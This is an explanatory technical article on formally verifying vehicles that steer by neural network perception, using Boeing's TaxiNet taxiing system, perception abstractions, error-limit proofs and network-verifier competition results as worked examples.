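# Formal verification of systems with neural network perception, and the assumptions it rests on

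## The system to be verified and what a safety proof must show

Formal verification proves, by mathematical argument or exhaustive computation, that a system has a stated property. Engineers apply it to circuits, communication protocols and control software, all of which have exact descriptions that a proof can start from. Self-driving cars, drones and some experimental aircraft estimate their position with a camera and a deep neural network, which together have no such description. The network learned its behaviour from training images rather than written rules, and the same stretch of road looks different at noon and at dusk. To prove anything about the whole vehicle, engineers replace the camera and network with a simpler model. The proof then depends on that model's assumptions, usually that the estimate never errs by more than a stated amount, or that its errors follow one fixed probability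 distribution.

The alternative to proof is to test the vehicle in simulation or in the field. Such tests work on full-scale systems, as Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, but they cover only the situations tested, so they guarantee nothing about the rest.

### Once round the closed loop

A vehicle of this kind runs in a closed loop: it senses, estimates its state, chooses an action, moves, and starts again from wherever it has moved to. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write one turn of the loop as four equations:

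o = g(s, e),  ŝ = h(o),  u = π(ŝ),  s′ = f(s, u)

Here s is the true state, for example an aircraft's distance from the centre-line and its heading. The sensor g produces an observation o, the camera image, which depends on s and on e, which stands for light, weather and other surroundings. The network h turns the image into ŝ, an estimate of the state. The controller π picks an action u using only this estimate, and the dynamics f, the physics of the vehicle, carry the true state s to the next state s′. "Perception" means g and h together, which take the true state to the estimate.

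A worked step makes the consequence visible. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the equations for an aircraft that taxis at v = 5 m/s with L = 5 m between its front and back wheels. With p for the distance from the centre-line, θ for the heading and φ for the steering angle, a time step Δt changes the state as follows:

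p ← p + vΔt sin θ,  θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,  where φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

Suppose an aircraft is 2 m off the centre-line and points 5 degrees away from it. With angles measured in degrees, the steering rule gives a steering angle of −3.68 degrees if the network's estimates are correct. After one second, computed as a single step, the aircraft is 2.44 m out and its heading error has dropped to 1.3 degrees. If the network instead estimates the heading as −1 degree, the steering angle is only −1.04 degrees. The aircraft is again 2.44 m out after one second, but it still points 4.0 degrees away. After another second it is 2.78 m out, 23 cm further than the 2.55 m that correct estimates would have given. The danger comes from successive misreadings, because each cycle of the loop starts from the state in which the previous one ended.

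### TaxiNet

Several methods in this field share a test case, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre-line while it taxis. Boeing developed it for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network called TaxiNet that estimates the aircraft's position from each image, and a handwritten controller that converts the estimate into a steering angle.

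The network outputs the cross-track error (cte), which is the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre-line, and the heading error (he), which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and that line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed a version with 24 layers that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Their industrial partner supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must stay on the taxiway (|cte| ≤ 8 m), and |he| must not exceed 35 degrees, because the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre beyond that angle.

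In this system, a change in the surroundings e can change ŝ even when s stays the same. Fremont and colleagues noticed that an early version of TaxiNet performed erratically on cloudless afternoons, although the runway was bright and clear. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it for the rest of the day. When they switched off shadows in the flight simulator, the erratic behaviour stopped.

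Published results concern different networks and different limits on how far the aircraft may stray from the centre-line. Katz and colleagues verified a much smaller network, which takes a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, and they placed the runway edges 10 m from the centre-line. In the study by Fremont and colleagues, Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft track the centre-line to within 1.5 m. A proof for the 10 m limit does not establish that the aircraft meets a tighter one.

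### Safety properties and model checking

A safety property states that something bad never happens. An example is "the aircraft never leaves the taxiway", which a single run that leaves the taxiway refutes. A computer needs the property in a formal language, usually temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. Fremont and colleagues wrote Boeing's requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centre-line as □(cte ≤ 1.5). For runs that start well off the centre-line, they used a weaker formula, which requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 m at some point in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the simulation ends.

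The same requirement is often stated as a reachability question: can the system get from a permitted starting state to an error state? Some specifications also require the system to reach a goal region. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, call a system safe if every run enters a goal region at some step and never touches an unsafe region. For taxiing, they let the goal region cover the whole state space, so the system only has to avoid crossing the runway's edge.

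Simulation can disprove a safety property but cannot prove it. Fremont and colleagues simulated over 4,000 randomly chosen runs of an early version of TaxiNet, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of them. Even if it had stayed on the runway in every simulated run, it could still have left the runway in a run they did not simulate.

If a model is small enough to search, a program called a model checker can explore every state the model can reach and either confirm the property or return a run that violates it. Păsăreanu and colleagues reduced the taxiing problem to a model small enough to check this way. It has five classes of position and three of heading (left, straight and right), for 15 combinations, plus error states for an aircraft that has left the taxiway or turned too far. The controller can steer the aircraft left, right or straight ahead.

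Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre-line, pointing straight ahead. If every estimate is correct, the controller always orders "straight", the state never changes, and no error state is reachable. But if the network can report anything, it can report "on the centre-line, pointing left". The controller then orders a right turn, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the centre-line and pointing right. If the network repeats the wrong report, the controller orders a second right turn, which in this model takes the aircraft into the heading error state. A model checker can return this two-step run as its counterexample.

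In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) first check the system with perfect estimates, to find and fix faults in the controller and dynamics that have nothing to do with vision. Fremont and colleagues did something similar in simulation, repeating the failed runs with the true position and heading fed to the controller. All of those runs then met the requirement for starts off the centre-line, indicating that the network had caused the failures.

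### Abstraction and soundness

The model with 15 combinations is an abstraction, a simpler model that stands in for part of a system in a proof. It has finitely many states, but a real aircraft can be at any of infinitely many distances from the centre-line. An abstraction is sound if it includes every behaviour of the thing it replaces, though it may include others too. If a sound abstraction cannot reach an error state, neither can the real system, because the model checker has examined everything the real system can do.

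Katz and colleagues built an abstraction of this sort for the motion of their aircraft. They cut the space of positions and headings into 16,384 rectangular cells and computed, for each cell, limits on where the aircraft could be one step later. Suppose, to take rounder numbers than theirs, that a cell holds all positions from 2.0 to 2.2 m and all headings from 4 to 5 degrees. At 5 m/s, one second later the aircraft is somewhere between 2.35 and 2.64 m out. That range overlaps several cells, and the abstraction allows the aircraft to be anywhere in any of them, including spots that no real run from the starting cell arrives at. Each cell c then receives a value F(c). Cells beyond the runway's edge have the value 1, and for every other cell

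F(c) = max F(c′), taken over all cells c′ that the aircraft may occupy next.

A cell c therefore gets the value F(c) = 1 if even one possible path from it reaches the edge of the runway. If F(c) = 0, the aircraft is safe from every state in the cell. If F(c) = 1, the result is inconclusive, because the runs that leave the runway may exist only in the abstraction. Coarse abstractions take little computation to analyse but leave many cells undecided. An unsound abstraction is worse, because it may omit a real run that leaves the runway, so F(c) = 0 would no longer prove that the aircraft is safe.

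Engineers who build an abstraction from measurements can seldom claim outright that it is sound, because different data would have produced a somewhat different model. Peper and colleagues define a weaker notion. An abstraction is statistically sound at level α if, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the data, it contains the true system's behaviour. With α = 0.05, the procedure would produce an abstraction that omits the true behaviour for at most one data set in twenty.

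### Guarantees for every run and guarantees with a probability

Akinwande and colleagues seek a guarantee that the system stays safe from any permitted starting state, under any condition in a stated set. The guarantee does not depend on how often each condition occurs. It covers fog, for example, only if the set includes fog.

Other methods compute how likely a failure is. Păsăreanu and colleagues use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the probability that the taxiing system eventually reaches an error state. They write this as P=?[F(cte = −1)], where F means "eventually" and −1 marks the error state. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) also find the starting conditions from which the probability of failure stays below the largest value a user will accept. A careful result includes both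 the probability of failure, which concerns runs of the system, and the α in statistical soundness, which concerns the data behind the model.

Estimating a probability from data requires an assumption about how the data were gathered. Samples are independent and identically distributed if each comes from the same probability distribution and none affects the chances of another. A thousand consecutive frames from one cloudless afternoon are poor evidence because they share the same sun and nearly the same shadow. Independence also matters within a run. Suppose the network wrongly reports "pointing left" one time in ten. Two such errors in a row were enough to reach the error state above. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is one in a hundred. If a shadow causes the error and is still there at the next step, the chance may be close to one in ten.

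Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which data were gathered and those in which the system is used. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet's heading estimates were correct for 91.25% of a set of bright images but 53.87% of a set of dark ones. A failure probability computed from the bright images is correct for bright days but gives no guarantee for an aircraft taxiing at dusk. In their closed-loop analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent draws from one distribution of inputs and that this distribution stays fixed over time.

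Many of these methods treat the network as a black box. The engineer can run it on any image and record the output, but the analysis does not use its weights or internal structure. Păsăreanu and colleagues need only this access to build their probability model, whose size does not depend on the number of parameters in the network. Katz and colleagues instead gave the network to a verification tool that works through it layer by layer to compute limits on its output, which is one reason they used such a small network.

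### Proving the parts separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove a property of a large system without analysing it all at once. The engineer proves each part safe under assumptions about the others, and then shows that the others meet those assumptions. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues, in their work on generating assumptions, put the controller and the dynamics into one part, M₁, and the camera and the network into another, M₂. With P for the safety property and A for the assumption, their rule has two premises:

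1. M₁ satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. The assumption might be that the estimated position is never wrong by more than one metre. An engineer can establish premise 1 with a model checker, since the controller is ordinary software and the dynamics follow known equations. Premise 2 depends on a camera, a large network and the weather, and Păsăreanu and colleagues judged it infeasible to check formally. They proposed instead to monitor the network's outputs during operation and to use the assumption to guide training and testing.

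## Why perception is replaced by an abstraction, and why that needs assumptions

To verify perception directly, an engineer would have to prove that for every state s and all permitted surroundings e, the estimate h(g(s, e)) is close enough to s to keep the vehicle safe. This is difficult because no formula over pixels defines a correct estimate, the camera and the scene are hard to model, and the networks are large. Verification tools can now handle larger networks, but they cannot supply the formula or a model of the scene, so engineers replace perception with an abstraction and have to make assumptions about it.

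### The three obstacles

A verifier needs a specification, which is a formula that separates right outputs from wrong ones. For a program that sorts a list, a short formula can require that the output hold the same items in ascending order. For a lane detector, the formula would have to determine where the lane lies from an array of pixel values, whether the road has worn paint, wet asphalt or patched concrete. Such a formula could be run in place of the network. Mitra and colleagues call it unrealistic to specify lane markings by the colour density of pixels.

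The requirement on the whole vehicle is far easier to write than one on the network alone. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated electric car that must stay within 2 m of the lane's centre, which a single inequality can express. Turning this into a requirement on the network is hard because the network's input is an image, which does not include the car's true position.

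The camera is no easier to describe. In the equation o = g(s, e), the function g covers the optics, the sun, the road surface and everything else in view. In the car that Hsieh and colleagues study, it also crops the picture, corrects the lens distortion and shrinks the result to 512 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 393,216 numbers. A mathematical model of g would have to determine which arrays of that size the camera can produce at a given spot in a given light. Hsieh and colleagues point out that engineers may not know all the conditions that matter, that these may change over time, and that nobody knows their exact effect on the image. They conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the sensor.

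Mitra and colleagues note that a network can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art networks. Formal verification is increasingly feasible for smaller networks.

### What network verifiers can do

VNN-COMP is an annual competition between tools that verify neural networks. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must prove that the outputs meet the condition for every permitted input, or return an input for which they don't.

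The most successful tools compute bounds on every neuron, layer by layer. For example, a toy network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum, although the true maximum is 1. A tighter method bounds each neuron from above by a straight line: max(0, x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1. Even these linear bounds become loose in deep networks, so the tools split the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x < 0, and bound each case separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so a tool may run out of time on a hard instance.

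Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The same tool had won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record. Its 2026 results on four sets of image networks were as follows:

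| Network | Property | Instances α,β-CROWN decided |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The class stays the same under small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| A cut-down YOLO object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still identifies the object after small changes to the image | 66 of 72 |
| Two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | The class stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
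| MetaRoom, classifiers of indoor objects with up to 7.4 million parameters | The class stays the same when the camera moves or turns by a tiny amount | 99 of 100 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are more than a thousand times smaller than VGG-16, yet the tool left 77 of their 200 instances undecided, partly because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simpler method could verify, which leaves only the harder ones.

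The verifiers also have bugs. The competition's organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were incorrect or came without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but that result is doubtful because the benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so false proofs there were unlikely to be detected. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

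### A limit on the input is not a limit on the error

Most of the image instances test whether the output stays put when the image changes a little. For a network that estimates a position, this stability property is

|h(o) − h(o₀)| ≤ δ  for every image o within ε of o₀.

Here o₀ is one particular photograph, ε is the most that any pixel value may change, and δ is the most that the estimate may move. A safety proof for the vehicle needs a different bound:

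|h(g(s, e)) − s| ≤ r  for every state s and all surroundings e.

ε is an amount of brightness, whereas r is a distance in metres. The stability property compares the network's output with its own output for a similar image, and does not involve the true state s. A network that outputs "on the centre-line" for every image satisfies the property with δ = 0 for any ε, but is wrong by 10 m when the aircraft is 10 m from the centre-line.

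Accuracy also does not imply stability. A network might estimate the position well in every picture its camera can take, yet its estimate could still change under tiny pixel changes that no camera would record. Hsieh and colleagues note that such inputs make the results of network verifiers conservative. A vehicle moves smoothly through the physical world, and the system as a whole may tolerate an occasional misreading.

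A stability proof does bound the estimation error on nearby images if the engineer knows the true state s₀ behind the photograph o₀. If the estimate for o₀ is off by a metres, the estimate for any image within ε of o₀ is off by at most a + δ metres. But few real images may lie that close. The transformer instances use ε = 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The shadow that disrupted TaxiNet on cloudless afternoons would darken the tarmac by many steps.

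The MetaRoom instances are closer to the physical world because their pixel limits correspond to camera movements, of about a hundredth of a millimetre either way along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers a hundredth of a millimetre in two millionths of a second. Each proof for movement along an axis spans 0.02 mm, so an engineer would need 50,000 of them to cover one metre, in one scene under one lighting condition.

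Faster tools would shorten that work, but they would not establish how images relate to positions. Mitra and colleagues note that network verifiers cannot check a relation between the true state and the estimate, because it is not a relation between the network's input and its output.

### The substitution theorem

The alternative is to leave the camera and the network out of the proof. Hsieh and colleagues replace them with a map M, which assigns a set of estimates to each state s and surroundings e. They count M as an abstraction of perception if the set always includes the estimate that the real system would produce:

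(1)  h(g(s, e)) ∈ M(s, e)  for every s and e.

In the closed loop with M, the estimate may be any member of the set, so one state can have several successors:

(2)  s′ ∈ { f(s, π(ŝ)) : ŝ ∈ M(s, e) }.

**Theorem.** If M satisfies (1), then every run of the real system is also a run of the loop with M. So if the loop with M cannot reach an unsafe state, neither can the real system.

To prove this, let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any real run in surroundings e. At step t the network's estimate is ŝₜ = h(g(sₜ, e)), and the next state is sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(ŝₜ)). By (1), ŝₜ belongs to M(sₜ, e), so (2) permits the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. This holds at every step, and the loop with M can also start at s₀, so the whole run is also a possible run of the loop with M. If the real run contained an unsafe state, the loop with M could therefore reach that state too.

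Hsieh and colleagues hold e fixed during a run. The same proof works when the light changes from one step to the next, if (1) holds for every value e takes.

The proof does not involve pixels, layers or weights. Once M replaces perception, long-established verification tools can handle the rest of the system. Hsieh and colleagues wrote their car's controller and dynamics in C and checked them together with M using CBMC, a program that verifies C code.

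The converse of the theorem is false. The loop with M may leave the lane even when the loop with the real network never does, because M can produce estimates that the real network never gives.

### Where the difficulty goes

Condition (1) concerns what a physical camera will record in all permitted conditions, so proving it runs into the same obstacles as direct verification. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their method shifts the problem to this condition, and offer statistical evidence instead of a proof. They sample states and conditions in a simulator and count how often the network's estimate falls inside M. With finer abstractions and a narrower range of conditions, the share of estimates inside M could exceed 90%.

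This share is a useful measure of fit, but (1) requires every estimate to fall inside M, so (1) is false if the share is 90%. The safety proof then covers only runs in which every estimate falls inside M. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the share as the probability that the car is safe, because they drew their samples uniformly, and states and conditions may occur in quite different proportions on real roads.

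Even passing every test in a finite set would not prove (1). If 0.1% of estimates fell outside M, a run of 3,000 independent tests would still contain no violations about one time in twenty. At ten images a second, a 0.1% violation rate means one violation every 100 seconds on average. The one-in-twenty figure also assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the images in use.

Premise (1) needs no evidence if M(s, e) contains every possible estimate, because it is then always true. But the proof then cannot rule out any action the controller is capable of. For example, the aircraft that steers by φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂ might start on the centre-line, pointing straight ahead. If the network outputs p̂ = −8 m and θ̂ = −9.3 degrees at every step, whatever the camera image, the controller holds the steering at 10 degrees and the aircraft follows a circle with a radius of about 28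 m. It crosses the runway's edge, 10 m from the centre-line, after about five seconds.

If M allows every estimate, it allows this run, so no model checker can certify the aircraft as safe. A model checker can then prove only properties that hold however the aircraft steers. For instance, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s cannot get 10 m off the centre-line within the first second.

Mitra and colleagues describe a method by Păsăreanu and colleagues that starts by letting the network report anything. The method then computes the weakest assumption that keeps the system safe, expressed as the sequences of estimates the network may produce. Someone must still show that the real network meets this assumption.

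At the opposite extreme, M(s, e) could contain only the estimate that the real system would give. This M also satisfies (1), but the engineer would need the camera and the network to compute it. A useful M has to exclude some estimates without reproducing perception exactly, and the engineer has to justify excluding them.

### Three kinds of restriction

A limit on error excludes estimates that are too far from the truth. In its simplest form, M(s, e) contains every ŝ with |ŝ − s| ≤ r, with the same r in all states and conditions. If the aircraft's estimates are never wrong by more than 1 m and 2 degrees, the steering angle is never more than 0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.62 degrees from the angle correct estimates would give. That rules out the constant 10-degree turn from the centre-line. Mitra and colleagues consider a single limit workable in fairly stable surroundings but too restrictive when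 the surroundings vary more, because an r large enough for the worst light also applies in the best light. Perception contracts address this by letting the allowed error differ from state to state.

An analysis can assume a known distribution of error, which specifies how often each estimate occurs in each state but may still allow every estimate. The analysis then yields a probability of failure instead of a guarantee for every run. This assumption can be wrong even if no single estimate is unusual, for instance when the network makes a familiar mistake more often at dusk than it did in the test images.

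A model of the sensor replaces g with something simpler, such as a geometric description of the camera or a second neural network that generates images, and keeps the real network h. The true state is now an input to the model, so a network verifier can compare the estimate with it. In a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark of this kind, a generator turns the distance to the vehicle ahead, plus four numbers that represent the surroundings, into an image, and another network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the input distance. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of the 21 instances and found counterexamples for 12. The proofs apply to a real camera only if the generator can produce the images that the camera would take.

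### Are the assumptions too rigid?

Peper and colleagues argue that existing proofs for vision-based systems depend on "rigid assumptions", such as bounded errors or a single known distribution, and that this limits the validity of the guarantees, especially in diverse and uncertain environments.

A defender of these methods can answer that every proof is conditional. A proof about a computer chip assumes that the supply voltage stays within its range, and a proof about a taxiing aircraft assumes something about its speed. The method that Peper and colleagues propose also assumes that the controller and the dynamics are known and deterministic, that the recorded runs are independent draws from one distribution, and that the surroundings e are drawn from a fixed distribution at each step. An objection merely to the presence of an assumption would fail, because the example of the aircraft with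 unrestricted estimates shows that almost nothing can be proved without one.

A safety proof that assumes a limit on perception error does not cover a run in which any error exceeds that limit. If the limit is 1 m and one image in a long run produces an error of 1.1 m, the aircraft may well be safe, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Engineers can leave a margin, for instance by proving safety for errors of up to 1.5 m when tests have shown none above 1 m. But a larger limit allows more behaviour in the abstraction, so the proof may fail.

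A more serious problem is that proving a system safe under an assumption does not establish whether the assumption holds at a particular airport in November. Peper and colleagues call this a fundamental gap between verification and the validity of its assumptions in the deployed system. They surveyed earlier work and found no method that gives guarantees once visual conditions differ from those its model was built for.

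It is fair to criticize these proofs for missing measurements, but not for making assumptions, since some assumption will always be necessary. Engineers can gather evidence on whether a given assumption holds. Peper and colleagues do this by attaching to the proof a measured probability that the model still fits the new surroundings. Perception contracts can also be adjusted. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that shrinks the set of permitted conditions, such as the range of sun angles, until the contract both fits the data and supports the safety proof.

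Measuring these errors requires the true state, because an error is the difference between the estimate and the true state. A simulator supplies the true state for every image, and an instrumented test vehicle can supply it at greater expense. In ordinary service the error can't be measured this way, because the vehicle has only the estimate. If it had a better source for its position, it could use that to steer instead.

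## Assuming a fixed limit on perception error

The simplest restriction on perception is a fixed limit ε on its error. An engineer chooses ε, proves that the vehicle stays safe as long as every estimate is within ε of the true state, and then argues that the network's errors never exceed ε.

### A worked example

Let x be an aircraft's distance from the centre-line in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step the network reports x + e, where e is its error. The controller steers back by a fraction k of the reported distance, and a disturbance d, such as a gust of wind, pushes the aircraft sideways:

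x′ = x − k(x + e) + d,  with |e| ≤ ε, |d| ≤ D and 0 < k ≤ 1.

This toy model leaves out the heading. If |x| is at most ε + D/k at one step, it is at most ε + D/k at the next. To prove this, write x′ as (1 − k)x − ke + d. Then

|x′| ≤ (1 − k)|x| + kε + D ≤ (1 − k)(ε + D/k) + kε + D = ε + D/k.

An invariant is a set of states that no run can leave. With k = 0.5, ε = 3 m and D = 1 m, the aircraft stays within 5 m of the centre-line, well inside the 8 m limit for TaxiNet. No smaller bound would hold, because an aircraft 5 m to the right of the centre-line stays there if the network always reports it 3 m too far left and the wind always pushes it 1 m to the right.

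The formula also gives a requirement for the perception team. Since ε + D/k must not exceed 8 m and D/k is 2 m, the proof holds for any ε up to 6 m.

Suppose that one error exceeds the 3 m limit. The aircraft is 5 m to the left, the network estimates that it is 15 m to the right, an error of 20 m, and the wind pushes it 1 m further left. Then x′ = −2.5 − 10 − 1 = −13.5, so a single wrong estimate puts the aircraft 5.5 m beyond the edge. Even if every later error stays within the limit, the aircraft can still be 9.25 m to the left one step later.

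In general, one error of size E can carry the aircraft as far as ε + D/k + k(E − ε). Raising k tightens the guarantee when errors stay within the assumed limit, but it also lets a large error beyond that limit carry the aircraft farther. Raising k to 1 shrinks the invariant from 5 m to 4 m, but the same 20 m error could then put the aircraft 21 m out.

### Why a fixed limit is attractive

The proof assumes only one thing about the errors, that each stays within the limit. It therefore holds even if the errors all point the same way, occur at the worst moments, or come from an attacker who knows exactly where the aircraft is, and the engineer doesn't need to know how likely different errors are.

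The fixed limit matters most when errors are correlated. Suppose there is no wind and the error is +3 m or −3 m with equal chance, independently at each step. The errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of x settles at about 1.7 m. If a shadow instead holds the error at −3 m, the aircraft drifts to 3 m from the centre-line and stays there. The proof with a fixed limit covers both cases.

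The proof also survives retraining, since a new network needs only new evidence that its errors stay within ε.

### Average errors and clean test sets

An average error cannot show that every error stays within the 3 m limit. A network that is exactly right on 999 images and wrong by 20 m on the thousandth violates the limit, yet its mean error is 2 cm. Another network that is wrong by 2.9 m on every image never violates it, though its mean error is 145 times as large. A mean does restrict how often large errors occur, but it puts no useful limit on the largest one. If the mean is 2 cm, for example, at most 0.67% of errors can reach 3 m.

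A test set in which no error exceeds ε is better evidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested their version of TaxiNet, which sorts positions across the taxiway into five classes, on 11,108 images. It classified 62.39% of them correctly. No error exceeded a limit of two classes, and 311 errors were that large.

Suppose that the images are independent draws from the conditions of use, and let q be the true rate of violations. A clean set of this size has probability (1 − q)^11,108, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 0.027%. With 95% confidence, then, the violation rate is at most 0.027%. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent frames is

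1 − (1 − 0.00027)^1,000 ≈ 24%.

At ten frames a second, 1,000 frames is 100 seconds of taxiing. The engineer would need about 298,000 clean images to bring the 24% down to 1%. Consecutive frames are not independent, so they give a weaker bound on q.

A limit of two classes is also too loose to be much use, because it allows the network to classify an aircraft at the side of the taxiway as being on the centre-line. The network did this for 303 of the 1,027 images from the two outermost classes. Tightening the limit to one class would exclude those errors, but the network exceeded that limit on the 311 images.

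### Smoothness and nearness to the training data

Testing more images is one way to support a limit. Another is to assume that perception changes smoothly, so that its error at an untested position is close to its error at a tested position nearby. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, built a proof on this idea for vehicles with known linear dynamics. Write e(x) for the error in state x. Their premise is that, for every state x within a distance r of a training state x_d,

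|e(x) − e(x_d)| ≤ S|x − x_d|.

If no training error exceeds R₀, the error in state x is at most R₀ + S|x − x_d|, where x_d is a training state and S limits how fast the error grows with distance from it. This limit is useful only while the vehicle stays near its training data, and large perception errors could drive it away from that data.

Two inequalities break the circle. Let η be the furthest the vehicle would stray from the training states with perfect perception, and let G be the furthest that errors of size 1 can displace it. If ρ is its actual distance from the training states and ε its largest error, then

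ρ ≤ η + Gε  and  ε ≤ R₀ + Sρ.

When SG < 1, solving them gives ρ ≤ (η + GR₀)/(1 − SG) and ε ≤ (R₀ + Sη)/(1 − SG). The smoothness premise holds only out to r, so ρ must not exceed r. That is the condition in the theorem:

G ≤ (1 − η/r) / (S + R₀/r).

The printed theorem's limit on ε has η where this derivation gives Sη, so the printed limit is too small if S is greater than 1.

In the taxiing example, G = 1, because a constant error of 1 m displaces the aircraft by 1 m, and η = D/k = 2 m. Suppose the training images come from the centre-line, the perception error on them is at most 0.5 m, and the smoothness premise holds out to r = 4 m. If the error grows by at most 0.2 m per metre, the right-hand side is 1.54 and the condition holds. The error then stays below 1.13 m and the aircraft stays within 3.13 m of the centre-line. If the error can grow by up to 0.5 m per metre, the right-hand side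 falls to 0.8 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Dean and colleagues estimate S by sampling states around each training point and taking the steepest change in error they observe. The true value may be higher, and their correction for this depends on another smoothness constant, which they assume. The number of samples grows with the number of state variables rather than the number of pixels, which makes the method practical for a vehicle with few state variables.

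They tested the method on 800 by 600 pixel dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator, using a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. The vehicle followed a simplified model of position and velocity. Controllers that met the condition kept the vehicle near the training data, whereas standard controllers drove it away from the data until perception failed. The theory assumes that the image depends only on the vehicle's state, so the premise would need to be checked again whenever the light changes. They also warn that the proof needs a worst-case bound, and that resampling the data, a common statistical technique, does not generally give a consistent estimate of a maximum.

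Later work in this line covers more complex vehicles. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear dynamics and uses measured errors to fit an error limit that varies with the state. The fitting procedure penalises data points above the limit but does not forbid them. A simulated car violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 runs, while a simulated quadrotor and humanoid robot had no violations. The paper's theorem rules out violations when its premises hold, so at least one premise must have failed in the runs with violations. Leeman and colleagues describe the fitted limit as most reliable near the calibration data and recommend refitting it for a new environment.

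It may also be possible to build perception so that large errors cannot occur. A project described on CPS-VO, a site for research on computer-controlled physical systems, proposes monotone networks, whose output never falls when an input rises. If an input lies between two tested inputs in every coordinate, the output must lie between the two tested outputs, which gives a limit without statistics. The project also proposes a supervisor that uses geometric matching of laser scans to enforce a guaranteed limit by overriding the network's output.

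### Barrier functions with a margin for error

An error limit can also restrict what the vehicle does while it is moving. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, designed a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. It relies on a barrier function b(x), which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a vehicle whose motion depends linearly on the command u, the rate of change of b has the form a(x) + c(x)·u. With perfect knowledge of x, the vehicle stays safe if every command satisfies

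a(x) + c(x)·u ≥ −κ(b(x)),

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. So b may fall while the vehicle is well inside the safe region, but not at the edge.

The filter has only an estimate x̂. Let L_a, L_c and L_κ be the fastest rates at which a(x), c(x) and κ(b(x)) can change with the state. An error of at most ε can shift the inequality by at most ε(L_a + L_κ + L_c‖u‖), so the filter subtracts that amount:

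a(x̂) + c(x̂)·u − ε(L_a + L_κ + L_c‖u‖) ≥ −κ(b(x̂)).

b is a measurement-robust control barrier function if, for every estimate that can arise in the safe region, some command satisfies this condition with strict inequality. The guarantee also requires ε to bound the error for every image the camera can take in that region, though ε may differ from image to image.

For a robot that moves straight towards a wall, let b be its distance x from the wall, u its velocity and κ(b) = 0.5b. The condition becomes u ≥ −0.5(x̂ − ε), so the robot must act as if the wall were ε closer than it appears. With an estimate of 5 m and ε = 1 m, it may approach at 2 m/s instead of 2.5 m/s. If its estimates are actually 2 m too long, the filter still allows it to hit the wall at 0.5 m/s.

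Dean and colleagues also turn the condition around to find how much error a barrier function can tolerate. It is enough that, at every safe state x,

ε(x) < max{ ‖c(x)‖ / (2L_c),  (a(x) + κ(b(x))) / (2(L_a + L_κ)) }.

The first term is large where commands strongly affect b, and the second is large where the vehicle is safe without any command. Perception must be most accurate where both terms are small, and the paper recommends collecting training images most densely there. It also says that machine learning research tends to favour mean error over error limits that hold at every point.

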